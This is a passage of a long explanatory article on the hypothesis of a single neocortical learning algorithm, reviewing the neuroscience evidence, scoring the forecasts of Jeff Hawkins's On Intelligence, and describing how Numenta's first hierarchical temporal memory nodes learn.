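# Claims to Have Found the Cortex's Algorithm: Numenta, Vicarious and the Forecasts of On Intelligence

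## The idea of a single learning algorithm in the neocortex

The common cortical algorithm is the hypothesis that all regions of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learn by the same procedure. Vision, hearing, movement and language would then differ only in what goes into the procedure and where the results go. The American engineer Jeff Hawkins, who invented the Palm Pilot handheld computer, built his 2004 book *On Intelligence* on this idea and founded Numenta in 2005 to turn it into software. Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta, left and started a second company, Vicarious, in 2010. People at both companies said they had found principles by which the cortex learns, and that machines built on those principles would be broadly intelligent. Their programs did well at some narrow tasks, but deep learning, a method that borrows far less from the cortex, came much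 closer to general capability. General capability here means competence across many unrelated tasks without a redesign for each.

### The sheet and its columns

The human neocortex, spread flat, would cover about as much as a dinner napkin. *Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter* describes the rhesus monkey's neocortex as a fairly uniform-looking sheet about 2 millimetres thick, with six layers by convention, each with its own mix of neurons and fibres. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann nevertheless divided the sheet into 52 areas based on the size, density and distribution of neurons across the layers. Anatomists had therefore recognised early on both the general plan and the dozens of distinguishable areas that figure in the later dispute.

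Signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In the standard wiring diagram, which comes from work on the visual cortex of cats, they arrive at layer 4. Cells there excite layers 2 and 3, which exchange signals with layer 5. Layer 5 drives layer 6 and structures below the cortex.

In the mid-1950s, Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, lowered electrodes into the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons stacked above one another responded to the same kind of stimulus. When the electrode moved sideways, the response changed abruptly about every half millimetre, as Haueis and Margulies (2026) recount in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*. Mountcastle called each vertical group a column. *Columnar connectome* describes a column as tens of thousands of neurons that are not identical in function but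 share a preference, so a single stimulus can excite the whole group. Mountcastle later proposed a second, much thinner unit, the minicolumn, a cord of cells a few hundredths of a millimetre across.

### Mountcastle's argument

In 1978 Mountcastle moved from anatomy to function. He proposed that cortical modules process their input in a way that is "qualitatively similar in all neocortical regions", and that no region is inherently motor or sensory. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* reproduces the passage.

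The argument for a single algorithm is that the same layers, cell types and connections appear throughout the neocortex, and that a region's connections to the rest of the brain can account for the slight differences between regions. If structure is a guide to function, the regions perform the same operation, and the visual cortex is visual because it receives input from the eyes. *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) describes the appeal of this idea, which is that any finding about one repeated module would hold for the whole cortex.

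Hawkins took the argument further. *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes *On Intelligence* as saying that Mountcastle "concludes" that there is "a common function, a common algorithm". The Information Philosopher points out that Mountcastle wrote only of a processing function. The difference matters because two regions could filter their inputs in broadly similar ways without sharing a single procedure that a programmer could write down and run. "Qualitatively similar" also allows for large differences in degree.

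Two further arguments appear in *Confusing cortical columns*, a thread on Numenta's forum. The first is that the human neocortex grew too fast for much new machinery to evolve, so it must have grown by copying existing machinery. The thread puts this growth at tens of thousands of years. Fossil skulls show that it took about two million, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. The second is that people learn skills their ancestors faced no pressure to learn, such as reading and programming. This is good evidence for a flexible learner somewhere in the brain, but weaker evidence that every region contains the same one.

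### The rewired ferrets

If a region's input determines how it works, then auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes should develop to work like visual cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They operated on ferrets one day after birth, cutting off the normal inputs to the auditory part of the thalamus and destroying one of the usual targets of the optic fibres. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the primary auditory cortex. Once the ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them striped patterns at various angles while imaging the surface of the cortex.

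Neurons in normal visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neighbours with the same preferred angle form patches. The rewired auditory cortex developed both the tuning and the patches. The strength of tuning did not differ significantly between four rewired animals and three normal ones. In two unoperated ferrets, the same stimuli produced no visual activity in auditory cortex.

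The map was rougher, though. Visual cortex contains "pinwheels", points around which the preferred angle rotates. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 of them per square millimetre in normal visual cortex and 1.1 in the rewired auditory cortex, where the patches were also larger and less regularly spaced. The pattern of long sideways connections between patches was partway between the normal auditory and visual patterns. Mriganka Sur, the senior researcher, described the result to MIT News as "less graceful organization".

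A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. Ferrets trained to respond differently to light and sound gave the response for light even when only the rewired pathway could have carried the signal. They lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The animals could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one.

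Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, draw a narrower conclusion from this result, which people often cite as proof that any piece of cortex can learn anything. They think the auditory cortex applied a generic computation it already had, the detection of a signal, to a new input, rather than taking on a new job. They note that the original investigators preferred much the same explanation, that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Auditory and visual cortex share a basic architecture, and nobody knows what would have happened if the visual fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and lacks some of those shared features.

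This reading gives real support to a common algorithm within the primary sensory areas, since Mountcastle predicted a shared computation, but almost no support for extending it to language and planning. The hypothesis would matter most there for building intelligent machines.

The other popular example, which is weaker evidence than the ferret experiments, comes from blind people. Their visual cortex is active when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer are unpersuaded by this example too, because most of the effect lies in higher visual areas that may respond to several senses in sighted people anyway, and the disturbance from magnetic pulses spreads beyond the point of stimulation.

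### Objections from anatomy

The column has had a hard time as a scientific unit. On its fiftieth anniversary the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded that it "may have no function", as *The life of the cortical column* recalls. Haueis and Margulies lay out why the doubts have lasted:

- Nobody can find the edges. Responses change abruptly from one column to the next, but stained tissue shows no boundary there. Minicolumns fare no better: in one set of measurements, 90% of synapses linked to neurons more than 100 micrometres outside the minicolumn.
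- Many areas have no columns in the required sense. In primary auditory cortex, for instance, maps of sound features often occupy particular layers and do not run through the full depth.
- Columns come and go between species, and even between individuals, with no visible effect on ability. Rats and squirrels have neurons sharply tuned to the angle of an edge but no columns for it. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate input from the two eyes.

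Haueis and Margulies conclude that neuroscientists should stop using "cortical column" as the name of a universal building block but can keep the term for other purposes. Those who still want a building block can use the "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of connections between cell types that has no fixed spatial borders.

Doubts about columns are less of a problem for the idea of a common algorithm, because the same learning procedure could operate everywhere in a continuous sheet without columns. They are more of a problem for theories that need the column as a unit, such as Hawkins's later proposal that each column learns models of whole objects.

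Differences in cells and wiring between cortical areas challenge the idea more directly. *Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* compares the input layer of visual cortex and touch cortex in adult mice. Nearly all the excitatory neurons were pyramid-shaped in visual cortex, while most were star-shaped in touch cortex. One class of inhibitory neuron also differed in form and received excitation from its neighbours only in touch cortex. As an alternative to one repeated circuit, the study proposes that evolution assembles different regions from a set of small circuit motifs. In marmosets, *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* reports that the density of one type of neuron varies roughly sixfold between areas, more than differences in overall neuron density can explain.

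The evidence from gene activity is mixed. *Cell-type specific transcriptomic signatures of neocortical circuit organization* reports that excitatory neurons in a frontal motor area of the mouse differ from those of the same class in visual cortex, while inhibitory neurons do not separate by region. But *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* notes that the difference becomes gradual when the areas in between are also sampled. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* supports uniformity, finding common neuron types, connection patterns and firing behaviour, though it compares species more than regions.

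Neuroscientists have not settled whether the neocortex uses a single learning algorithm. In 2014, *The atoms of neural computation*, published in *Science*, found no consensus that a canonical circuit exists, and in 2025 *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* still called the question "enduring". *Survey on cortical uniformity* went to 135 experts, but only six answered.

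### One algorithm with different settings

Defenders of the hypothesis accept the differences but argue that they matter little. In the Numenta forum thread *How homogeneous is the neocortex?*, Hawkins wrote that a common algorithm "doesn't mean there are no variations". The primary visual cortex of primates has layers that other mammals lack, but those mammals can still see. Hawkins regards the extra layers as tweaks to a shared design.

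*“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay on brain-like AI last revised in January 2026, gives a more careful version of the idea. One algorithm could run with different hyperparameters (settings such as how fast it learns) in different regions, different wiring between them and different measures of error to reduce. The essay also argues that a single algorithm would explain why the six-layered neocortex shades gradually into older, three-layered cortex, since an algorithm's settings can be changed gradually. Two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles, have no series of useful programs between them.

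The gradual slope in gene activity fits this picture, but it doesn't show that computation also varies gradually. The reply also weakens the hypothesis, which no longer rules out any difference that is counted as a "setting". The hypothesis still has content because the same essay predicts that a researcher who truly understood how one region works would be well on the way to understanding any other. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because nobody has a complete account of even one region.

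### Three claims that need separate evidence

Talk of a cortical algorithm tends to bundle together three claims:

1. The regions of the neocortex share a common learning algorithm.
2. A particular person or company has found it.
3. A machine running it would be generally capable.

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), a white paper for the successor to Numenta's research, calls the neocortex's common algorithm one of the most important discoveries about the brain. The project models its software's basic unit on the cortical column and aims to build a system that can solve any task the neocortex can.

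Each step can fail on its own. A common algorithm may exist even if every published candidate is wrong, and the anatomy constrains the candidates only loosely. A correct algorithm may also fall short of general capability when it runs alone. The cortex works with a thalamus, a brainstem and a body, and if *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* is right, the cortex starts out useless and depends on signals from elsewhere in the brain to learn the right things. The record of Numenta and Vicarious is evidence about whether anyone has found the algorithm and whether machines built on the proposed principles become general. It is weak evidence about whether the algorithm exists, because a program can fail by getting a real algorithm wrong.

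### Deep learning and the standard of comparison

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are made of many successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The weights usually start random, so the first outputs are useless. The designer picks a single measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text, and training adjusts all the weights to reduce this error.

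Backpropagation is the method that works out each weight's share of the blame. It begins at the output and moves back layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much E would change if a given weight w changed slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

Δw = −η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Even a weight in the first layer gets a correction that reflects the final result.

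Local learning, or Hebbian learning after the psychologist Donald Hebb, does without this. A connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, in the simplest case by Δw = η · x · y, where x and y are the two activities. Clay and colleagues describe learning in their own system as quick, associative and similar to Hebbian learning. A local rule can store an association after very few examples, so it could be data-efficient, reaching a given accuracy with little training. In its simple form, however, the rule does not take into account whether a change helped with the task.

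A generative model describes how data could have come about. A program can use one to recognise a distorted letter by searching for the hidden causes z (which letter, what shape, what is covering it) that best explain the image x. It looks for causes that make P(x | z) · P(z) large, which is the probability of the image given the causes, times the probability of the causes themselves. Many deep networks are generative models, but Vicarious built a different kind.

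In 2014 *The atoms of neural computation* noted that deep learning had so far made little progress in reasoning and language, and cited this alongside its doubts that uniform architectures could cover everything the cortex does. In July 2025 deep learning systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and such systems have improved since. A single such model can now hold a conversation, translate, answer questions about images and write working software without being redesigned for each task.

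## What On Intelligence claimed and forecast in 2004

Jeff Hawkins was an engineer at the chip maker Intel when a 1979 issue of *Scientific American* about the brain drew him to brain theory. *On Intelligence* recounts the refusals that followed. Intel would not pay for a research group on the brain. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejected his application in 1981, and as he remembers it, the people in its artificial intelligence laboratory saw no need to study real brains. Berkeley admitted him to its biophysics programme in 1986 but turned down his proposal for a doctorate on a theory of the neocortex, apparently because no professor there worked on anything similar, according to the Information Philosopher. Hawkins returned to the computer industry, where he founded the handheld computer company Palm in 1992 and later co-founded another, Handspring. In 2002 he started the Redwood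 Neuroscience Institute, a research centre for brain theory. Two years later he published the book, written for a general audience with Sandra Blakeslee, a science writer for *The New York Times*. It presents the theory in words, without equations or a computer program.

### The memory-prediction framework

The theory began in April 1986, when Hawkins looked around his office and imagined that a blue coffee cup he had never seen was standing there. He would notice it at once, without checking the hundreds of other objects in the room. He concluded that his brain must already have been expecting everything else. "The cortex is an organ of prediction", he wrote in chapter 5, and he held that understanding something means being able to predict it.

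To predict, the neocortex needs a particular kind of memory. Hawkins and Blakeslee give it four properties in chapter 4:

- It stores sequences. People can say the alphabet forwards but struggle to say it backwards, because they learned it in one order.
- It recalls by association. Part of a pattern brings back the whole, so a pair of shoes sticking out under a curtain calls up the child behind it. Engineers call this auto-associative memory.
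- It stores patterns in an invariant form, meaning one that stays the same when the details change. A listener recognises a tune in a new key even though every note is different.
- It is a hierarchy. Low regions handle small, fast-changing details such as edges, and high regions handle stable things such as faces.

An invariant memory is too general to predict anything specific. Someone who knows only that the next step in a tune is a major third cannot say which note is coming. Hawkins's answer is that the cortex combines the stored relation with the latest input:

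next note = last note heard + stored interval

If the last note was C and the stored interval is a major third, the prediction is E. Hawkins thought every region of the cortex did something like this all the time.

The hierarchy connects these memories. When a region recognises a familiar sequence, it passes up a "name", a set of cells that stays active for as long as the sequence lasts. The region above learns sequences of these names, so the patterns become more abstract at each step. Predictions travel down. A high region that has recognised a song sends predictions to the regions below, and each of them fills in more detail. Only input that doesn't match the prediction goes further up, until it reaches a region that can account for it. Something entirely new goes all the way to the hippocampus, an older structure that the brain needs to form new memories.

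Hawkins applied the same scheme to movement. In his account, the cortex first predicts seeing an arm move, and that prediction triggers the commands that move it.

### Opening an altered door

The book's own example, in chapter 5, is a front door that somebody has secretly altered while its owner was out. The framework would explain what happens next like this:

1. The sight of the porch is enough to recall the whole routine of coming home: reach, turn, push, step in.
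2. The memory is invariant. It works in daylight or at dusk, and with either hand.
3. The higher regions know that "opening my door" is under way and send predictions down. The lower regions combine these with the current position of the arm, and arrive at a specific expectation of how the knob will feel and when the fingers will touch it.
4. On an ordinary day every prediction comes true, and the owner walks in thinking about dinner.
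5. If the knob has moved an inch, the fingers close on nothing. The touch region has no match for this, so the mismatch goes up the hierarchy and the owner notices that something is wrong.

Higher regions then look for an explanation. *Review of "On Intelligence"*, a 2005 post by an AI hobbyist, gives the example of someone who walks to the bathroom at night and steps on wet carpet. The part of the cortex that expected dry carpet cannot explain the feeling, but a higher part remembers that there is a dog.

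Hawkins contrasted this with what he took to be the programmer's method, a database with a field for every property of the door. Nobody could list all the properties in advance, and neurons are too slow to search such a list. The example is good evidence that people carry detailed expectations they are not aware of, but much weaker evidence for the particular mechanism of names and layers, because any system that learned to predict touch and vision would also detect the moved knob.

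The account also gives little detail about learning. Hawkins relied on Hebbian learning, but a programmer would need to know exactly which connections change, by how much, and why those changes produce an invariant memory. *Review of "On Intelligence"* found that the book focused mostly on prediction and that learning remained "a bit more of an unknown".

### The case against AI and neural networks

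Hawkins thought artificial intelligence had gone wrong at the start, when the mathematician Alan Turing made behaviour the measure of intelligence by proposing to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Hawkins objected that a person can understand a story while reading it in silence, and that "you can be intelligent just lying in the dark". He cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to produce correct answers in Chinese. The answers look intelligent, but in Searle's view nobody in the room has understood anything. Hawkins's own test was whether a system has an internal memory of the world and uses it to make predictions.

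He also pointed out that programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue did one thing well and could do nothing else, and that in 2004 no computer understood language as well as a three-year-old.

Neural networks were closer to what Hawkins wanted, but they disappointed him too. In chapter 2 he set three conditions for any theory of the brain. It had to deal with time, because the senses deliver a changing stream. It had to explain feedback, because between the neocortex and the thalamus, the fibres running back towards the senses outnumber those running forward by almost ten to one. And it had to fit the physical structure of the cortex. The usual network of the 1980s had three rows of units and turned one fixed pattern into another. Backpropagation sent errors backwards only during training, so Hawkins did not count it as feedback.

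Hawkins also had practical reasons for doubt. At a conference in 1987, a company called Nestor was offering a neural network for recognising handwriting at a million dollars a licence. He went home and in two days designed a recogniser that didn't use a neural network. It became the basis of the text entry system on Palm's handhelds.

Chapter 4 adds an argument from speed. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to fire and reset, and a person can tell whether a photograph contains a cat in half a second. Simple division gives:

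0.5 s ÷ 0.005 s = 100 steps

Hawkins wrote that no computer could solve such a problem in a hundred steps, however many processors it had. He concluded that the brain must look up answers in memory rather than compute them.

This argument has aged badly. A deep network recognises a cat by passing the image through a fixed series of layers, and the units in each layer can all work at once. Each layer therefore counts as one step in Hawkins's sense, and there are often well under a hundred. His argument rules out long chains of serial instructions but not deep learning. His contrast between computing and remembering also fails, since a trained network computes with the weights that serve as its memory.

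### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the book's theory better than its attack on AI research. *Review of "On Intelligence"* accepted that AI researchers had neglected the brain, and the reviewer admitted putting off the problem of time in their own programs. The review rejected the claim that "computers and brains are built on completely different principles". The reviewer also doubted that the human way was the only way to build an intelligent machine, and that the cortex could begin as a blank slate, with nothing built in for seeing or moving. Still, the reviewer thought Hawkins was the first to describe the essentials of human intelligence in a compact, algorithmic way.

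Others complained that Hawkins had overlooked whole fields, such as automated planning, where prediction and feedback were already fundamental. One early reader, a chip designer, thought the book lacked a chapter connecting the theory of the cortex to the machines that were supposed to follow from it.

Hawkins himself raised the most serious objection, that a thinking machine need not resemble a brain, just as aeroplanes do not flap their wings and cars have wheels where cheetahs have legs. He again used the Chinese Room to argue in reply that matching behaviour is not enough for real understanding. But that argument gives no reason to expect that a machine built differently will fail to translate a letter or drive a car. Hawkins nonetheless ended the chapter with a forecast about engineering: "No other road will get us there."

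Hawkins had used the poor performance of computers as evidence that their designers were taking the wrong approach, so good performance has to count as evidence against that view. This weakens the possible defense that his forecast still stands because today's systems are not truly intelligent.

### The forecasts about machines

Most of the technology forecasts are in chapter 8. The scores below reflect what machines can do, regardless of method, unless the forecast names a method.

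| Forecast | Where | Score |
|---|---|---|
| To build intelligent machines, engineers must copy the neocortex: "No other road will get us there" | Chapter 2 | Refuted |
| Machines will "outstrip our abilities in high-level thought such as physics and mathematics" before anyone builds the robots of fiction | Prologue | Borne out in mathematics |
| With enough effort, "useful prototypes and cortical simulations within just a few years" | Chapter 8 | Too vague to score |
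| Within ten years, intelligent machines will be "one of the hottest areas of technology and science" | Chapter 8 | Borne out, through deep learning |
| Cortex-like memories will improve speech recognition "in the near term" | Chapter 8 | Refuted: deep learning did it |
| Smart cars and machines that understand language and images "seem possible to build" | Chapter 8 | Borne out |
| Intelligent machines will not "interact with us in humanlike ways" | Chapter 8 | Refuted |
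| Passing the Turing Test takes "most of the experiences and emotions of a real human" | Chapter 8 | Refuted for short conversations |
| People will trade trained machines, "selling and swapping the resultant memory configurations" | Chapter 8 | Borne out |
| Machines with suitable senses could predict the weather, and perhaps how proteins fold | Chapter 8 | Borne out, without special senses |
| Intelligent machines will be "one of the least dangerous, most beneficial technologies" | Chapter 8 | Undecided |
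| Within ten years, founders will start "the Intels and Microsofts of a new industry built on hierarchical memories" | Epilogue | Refuted |

Hawkins was good at predicting what intelligent machines would be useful for. He predicted that they would find mathematics easier than housework, because software improves quickly and motors and batteries do not. Deep learning systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, while a robot butler is still hard to build. He also saw that a trained machine, unlike a trained person, could be copied at almost no cost, and people now download and exchange the weights of trained networks much as he described. Some of his successful forecasts were hard to get wrong, though, because he presented the smart car, the weather machine and the protein machine only as possibilities.

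Hawkins's forecast about conversation was less accurate. He expected intelligent machines to sit in racks and basements, thinking about weather systems or power grids, because he believed a machine would have to live like a person to talk like one. In *Large language models pass the Turing test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time and then pick the human. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play a human character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat falls short of conversation "on all matters", as Hawkins put it, but the model had no body, no childhood and nothing built to give it emotions.

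Hawkins's forecasts also did badly where they depended on his own method. Speech recognition improved a few years later, but through deep networks. DeepMind, founded in 2010, fits the ten-year window for the new industry's great companies, but it worked on deep learning, not hierarchical memories like his.

Hawkins's list of engineering obstacles helps explain the misjudgement. He estimated that the cortex has 32 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) and that each could be stored in two bits, so a copy would need about 8 trillion bytes, or about eighty hard drives of the time. He thought the wiring might be "the biggest technical obstacle". The list omits the learning algorithm, which he seems to have thought close at hand. Hardware did become large enough, but this helped his rivals more than it helped him.

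### The eleven predictions about the brain

In the appendix Hawkins and Blakeslee did something rare in a popular book and listed eleven predictions that laboratories could test.

| | Prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cells in all areas of the cortex show "enhanced activity in anticipation of a sensory event" | Borne out in some areas; nobody has checked all |
| 2 | The more specific the expectation, the closer to the primary sensory areas these cells lie | Undecided |
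| 3 | They lie mainly in layers 2, 3 and 6 | Too vague: other layers are not ruled out |
| 4 | One class of cells in layers 2 and 3 takes its input mainly from layer 6 of higher regions | Undecided |
| 5 | "Name" cells stay active throughout a learned sequence | Too vague |
| 6 | Other cells in layers 2 and 3 respond to unexpected input and stay silent for expected input | Undecided, with evidence on both sides |
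| 7 | "The more novel the event the higher the unanticipated input should flow" | Borne out in part |
| 8 | Sudden understanding sends a cascade of predictions down the hierarchy | Undecided |
| 9 | Neurons "detect precise coincidences of synaptic input on thin dendrites" | Borne out |
| 10 | "Representations move down the hierarchy with training" | Undecided |
| 11 | Every area of the cortex forms invariant representations | Undecided |

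The fifth prediction was hard to test. Hawkins admitted that "we can't say what the activity of the name cells will look like" and allowed that it might be a single spike fired in unison, so a failure to find steady activity would not have refuted him.

The first forecast has held up well. In *Learned spatiotemporal sequence recognition and prediction in primary visual cortex*, Gavornik and Bear (2014) showed mice the same short series of striped patterns repeatedly for several days. The response in the primary visual cortex grew, but only for the trained order and timing. When the researchers left out one pattern, the cortex produced activity much like its response to that pattern. This is close to what Hawkins described, and it happened at the lowest level of the visual hierarchy. However, Hawkins already knew of similar evidence when he made the forecast, because Tony Zador's laboratory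 had told him about cells in the auditory cortex of rats that fired when the animal expected a sound and none came.

Prediction 9 concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Many models at the time treated a neuron as simply adding up its inputs. Hawkins needed a neuron that reacts to a few inputs arriving close together on one thin branch, so that a single cell could learn many separate patterns. He said, correctly, that the idea was not new. This was the only prediction whose failure he said would be difficult for the theory to survive. In *Dendritic discrimination of temporal input sequences in cortical neurons* (2010), Branco, Clark and Häusser used a laser to activate individual synapses along single dendrites in slices of rat brain. The same synapses produced different responses depending on the order and speed of activation, which could not happen if the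 neuron simply added up its inputs.

The sixth prediction matters more, because it is one of only two that Hawkins called both strong and novel (the other is the fourth, about wiring). In *Sensorimotor mismatch signals in primary visual cortex of the behaving mouse*, Keller, Bonhoeffer and Hübener (2012) had mice run through a virtual tunnel that moved past them at the speed of their own running. Now and then the researchers briefly froze the scene while the mouse kept running. Some neurons in layers 2 and 3 responded strongly to the freeze, as cells that signal a failed prediction should.

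Muzzu and Saleem (2021) offered a simpler explanation in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*. They showed mice drifting stripes whose motion had no connection with the animals' running. When the stripes stopped without warning, neurons still responded strongly. The responding neurons tended to prefer slow movement. Such neurons will fire when the scene halts, whether or not the brain had predicted anything.

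Westerberg and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of surprise from those of change in *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*. Mice and monkeys repeatedly saw the same image three times followed by a different one, until they should have expected the different image. On rare trials the fourth image matched the first three, so the animals saw something unexpected without any change in the image. If the cortex suppresses its response to what it predicts, the expected change should cause little activity and the unexpected repetition a lot. Instead, the expected change still produced widespread responses, and the unexpected repetition evoked a response only in higher areas.

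This counts against prediction 6 in the early visual areas, where the theory requires it to hold. It fits prediction 7 better, since the more abstract surprise did appear higher in the hierarchy. But Hawkins expected a surprise to start in the lower areas and move up, and this experiment found no sign of it there.

In prediction 11, Hawkins imagined a cell that would fire at either the sight or the name of Bill Clinton. Quian Quiroga, Reddy, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found something very similar in epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to different photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. That neuron was in the hippocampus, whereas Hawkins's claim was about every region of the neocortex.

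None of this refutes the theory, which Hawkins had made difficult to refute. He wrote that the failure of some predictions "wouldn't necessarily invalidate the entire thesis", because the cortex might do the same job in another way. The most successful predictions were those other researchers already shared. Of the two he thought were his own, one remains undecided, and some evidence counts against the other.

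### Did the book foresee language models?

*On Intelligence* put prediction at the centre of intelligence. Large language models also learn by predicting, in their case the next token, a word or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026), a blog post for engineers, compares the two and concludes that Hawkins was right about what the brain does but almost certainly wrong about how to engineer a machine to do it.

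Some passages have held up well. In chapter 5 a diner says "please pass me the", and the listener's brain expects salt, pepper or mustard, all at once and with different strengths. If the next word is "sidewalk", the listener knows something is wrong. A language model does much the same when it gives every possible next word a probability. Hawkins also wrote that behaviour is "best understood as a by-product of prediction". This describes a language model more exactly than it describes an animal, because the model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

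Predicting words was already an established method by 2004. Jeffrey Elman trained small neural networks to predict the next word of simple sentences in 1990, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural language model, trained with backpropagation, in 2003. Hawkins knew that speech recognition software used the probabilities of word transitions. He called this "a very simple form of prediction" and the systems that used it "still dumb", which was accurate in 2004. He did not expect that training a much larger network to predict words, on far more text, would produce systems that could translate, program and answer questions. He thought progress required a different kind of memory.

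In chapter 5, Hawkins credits the idea of the predicting brain to several earlier researchers, among them Donald MacKay in 1956 and Rodolfo Llinás in 2001, and does not claim to have invented it. He presents the book's contribution as putting the pieces together into one framework.

Considered separately from the mechanism, the aim of learning about the world by predicting what comes next has succeeded beyond what most people expected in 2004. To predict text well, a system has to learn a lot about grammar, facts and people, which lends some support to Hawkins's view that to know something is to be able to predict it. But developers don't rely on prediction alone. They go on to train their models' behaviour, using human preferences and whether answers are correct.

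The standard language model works differently from the mechanism Hawkins proposed, which was a hierarchy of sequence memories that constantly passed signals up and down and learned from the activity of neighbouring neurons. The language model has no connections running from its higher layers back to its lower ones while it computes a word. It learns by backpropagation, the method he dismissed, and its training relies on a score of its output, the "focus on behavior" that he called a fatal burden. It arguably meets his condition about time, since it works on sequences, but it does not meet his other two. Its success is therefore very weak evidence about whether his mechanism would have worked. Numenta's attempts to build the mechanism in software are better evidence.

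### The book's influence

*Review of "On Intelligence"* suggested that the book might affect AI over the following decade as much as neural networks or genetic algorithms had until then. The book's methods had far less influence than that, but it did bring people into the field, including some who later built the kinds of systems Hawkins had argued against. Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google's deep learning group, has said that Hawkins helped convince him, as a young professor, that a simple learning algorithm could reach general intelligence if scaled up. Ng applied that idea to deep networks, which Hawkins scoffs at.

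Working engineers were still reading the book thirteen years after publication. *Why neurons have thousands of synapses* (2017), a post on a blog about computer science papers, quoted the book's case for prediction at length before turning to Numenta's newer research. Hawkins said that year that he would change very little in the book. That is a fair position on the chapters about prediction, since much of the neuroscience remains open, but it is harder to defend for the claim that "No other road will get us there". By 2017 deep networks were already recognising speech and photographs, two of the near-term uses he had reserved for machines modelled on the cortex.

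## The first hierarchical temporal memory, 2005 to 2010

*On Intelligence* described the memory-prediction framework only in words. Dileep George, an electrical engineering student at Stanford who also worked at Hawkins's Redwood Neuroscience Institute, gave it a mathematical form. George and Hawkins recall in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009) that he saw it could become a problem in probability, in which a machine infers which hidden causes best explain a stream of input. In 2005 George and Hawkins founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm and started Handspring with Hawkins. They called their technology hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. This was the first HTM, as Numenta later reused the name for a quite different algorithm.

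Hawkins, Ahmad and Dubinsky (2010) wrote in *HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* that HTM could lead to machines that approach or surpass human performance at many kinds of mental work. A Numenta patent, *Hierarchical temporal memory system with enhanced inference capability*, lists more ordinary applications, such as filtering spam, rating loan applicants and spotting malicious network traffic. Numenta released NuPIC, a software platform that research organisations could mostly use for free.

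### What a node learns

The first HTM is a tree of nodes that all run the same procedure, a literal implementation of the idea of a common cortical algorithm. *Pattern Recognition by Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Maltoni, 2011) describes a typical tree for a 16-by-16-pixel image. Each of the sixteen nodes at the first level receives a 4-by-4-pixel patch. Each of the four nodes above them combines four patches, and a single node at the top covers the whole image and identifies the object.

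Training starts at the bottom and finishes one level before it begins the next. Each node goes through these steps:

1. It stores the patterns it sees, which George and Hawkins call coincidences. At the first level a coincidence is a small image patch, such as a vertical stroke at the left edge. If a new patch is close enough to a stored one, the node only adds to that one's count.
2. It keeps a table of how often each coincidence follows each other one.
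3. It divides the coincidences into groups whose members often follow one another. The standard method starts from one well-connected coincidence, adds the two or three that most often occur next to it, then adds their neighbours, and stops when it finds no new ones or the group reaches a maximum size of about ten.

At higher levels, a coincidence is a list of groups, one from each child node. For example, [5, 3, 1, 1] means group 5 in the first child, group 3 in the second and group 1 in the other two.

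The second step explains the word "temporal". If a thin vertical stroke moves one pixel to the right, its new image shares no black pixels with the old one, so a program that compares pixels treats the two as unrelated. But because a moving stroke produces one pattern right after the other, the node can learn to group them without labels. Only the top node needs labels, because it sorts its coincidences by object category instead of grouping them by time.

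In practice the movement was artificial. George and Hawkins made short films by sliding and resizing still drawings, and Maltoni moved each image in a zigzag across the field of view. The systems therefore learned which patterns were shifted copies of each other, which is a much smaller task than learning how the world changes over time.

### The formulas

Once trained, a node turns its input into a message for its parent in two steps. It first rates each coincidence cᵢ by how well it fits the input. At the first level the rating depends on the distance between the stored patch and the actual patch x:

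yᵢ = exp(−‖cᵢ − x‖² / σ²)

where σ sets how much difference the node tolerates. At higher levels the rating is a product over the m child nodes:

yᵢ = λ₁[cᵢ(1)] × λ₂[cᵢ(2)] × … × λₘ[cᵢ(m)]

Here cᵢ(k) is the group that the coincidence requires from child k, and λₖ is the message from that child, with one number per group. Multiplying is correct only if the children's evidence is independent given the coincidence.

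The node then rates each group g by a weighted sum over its coincidences:

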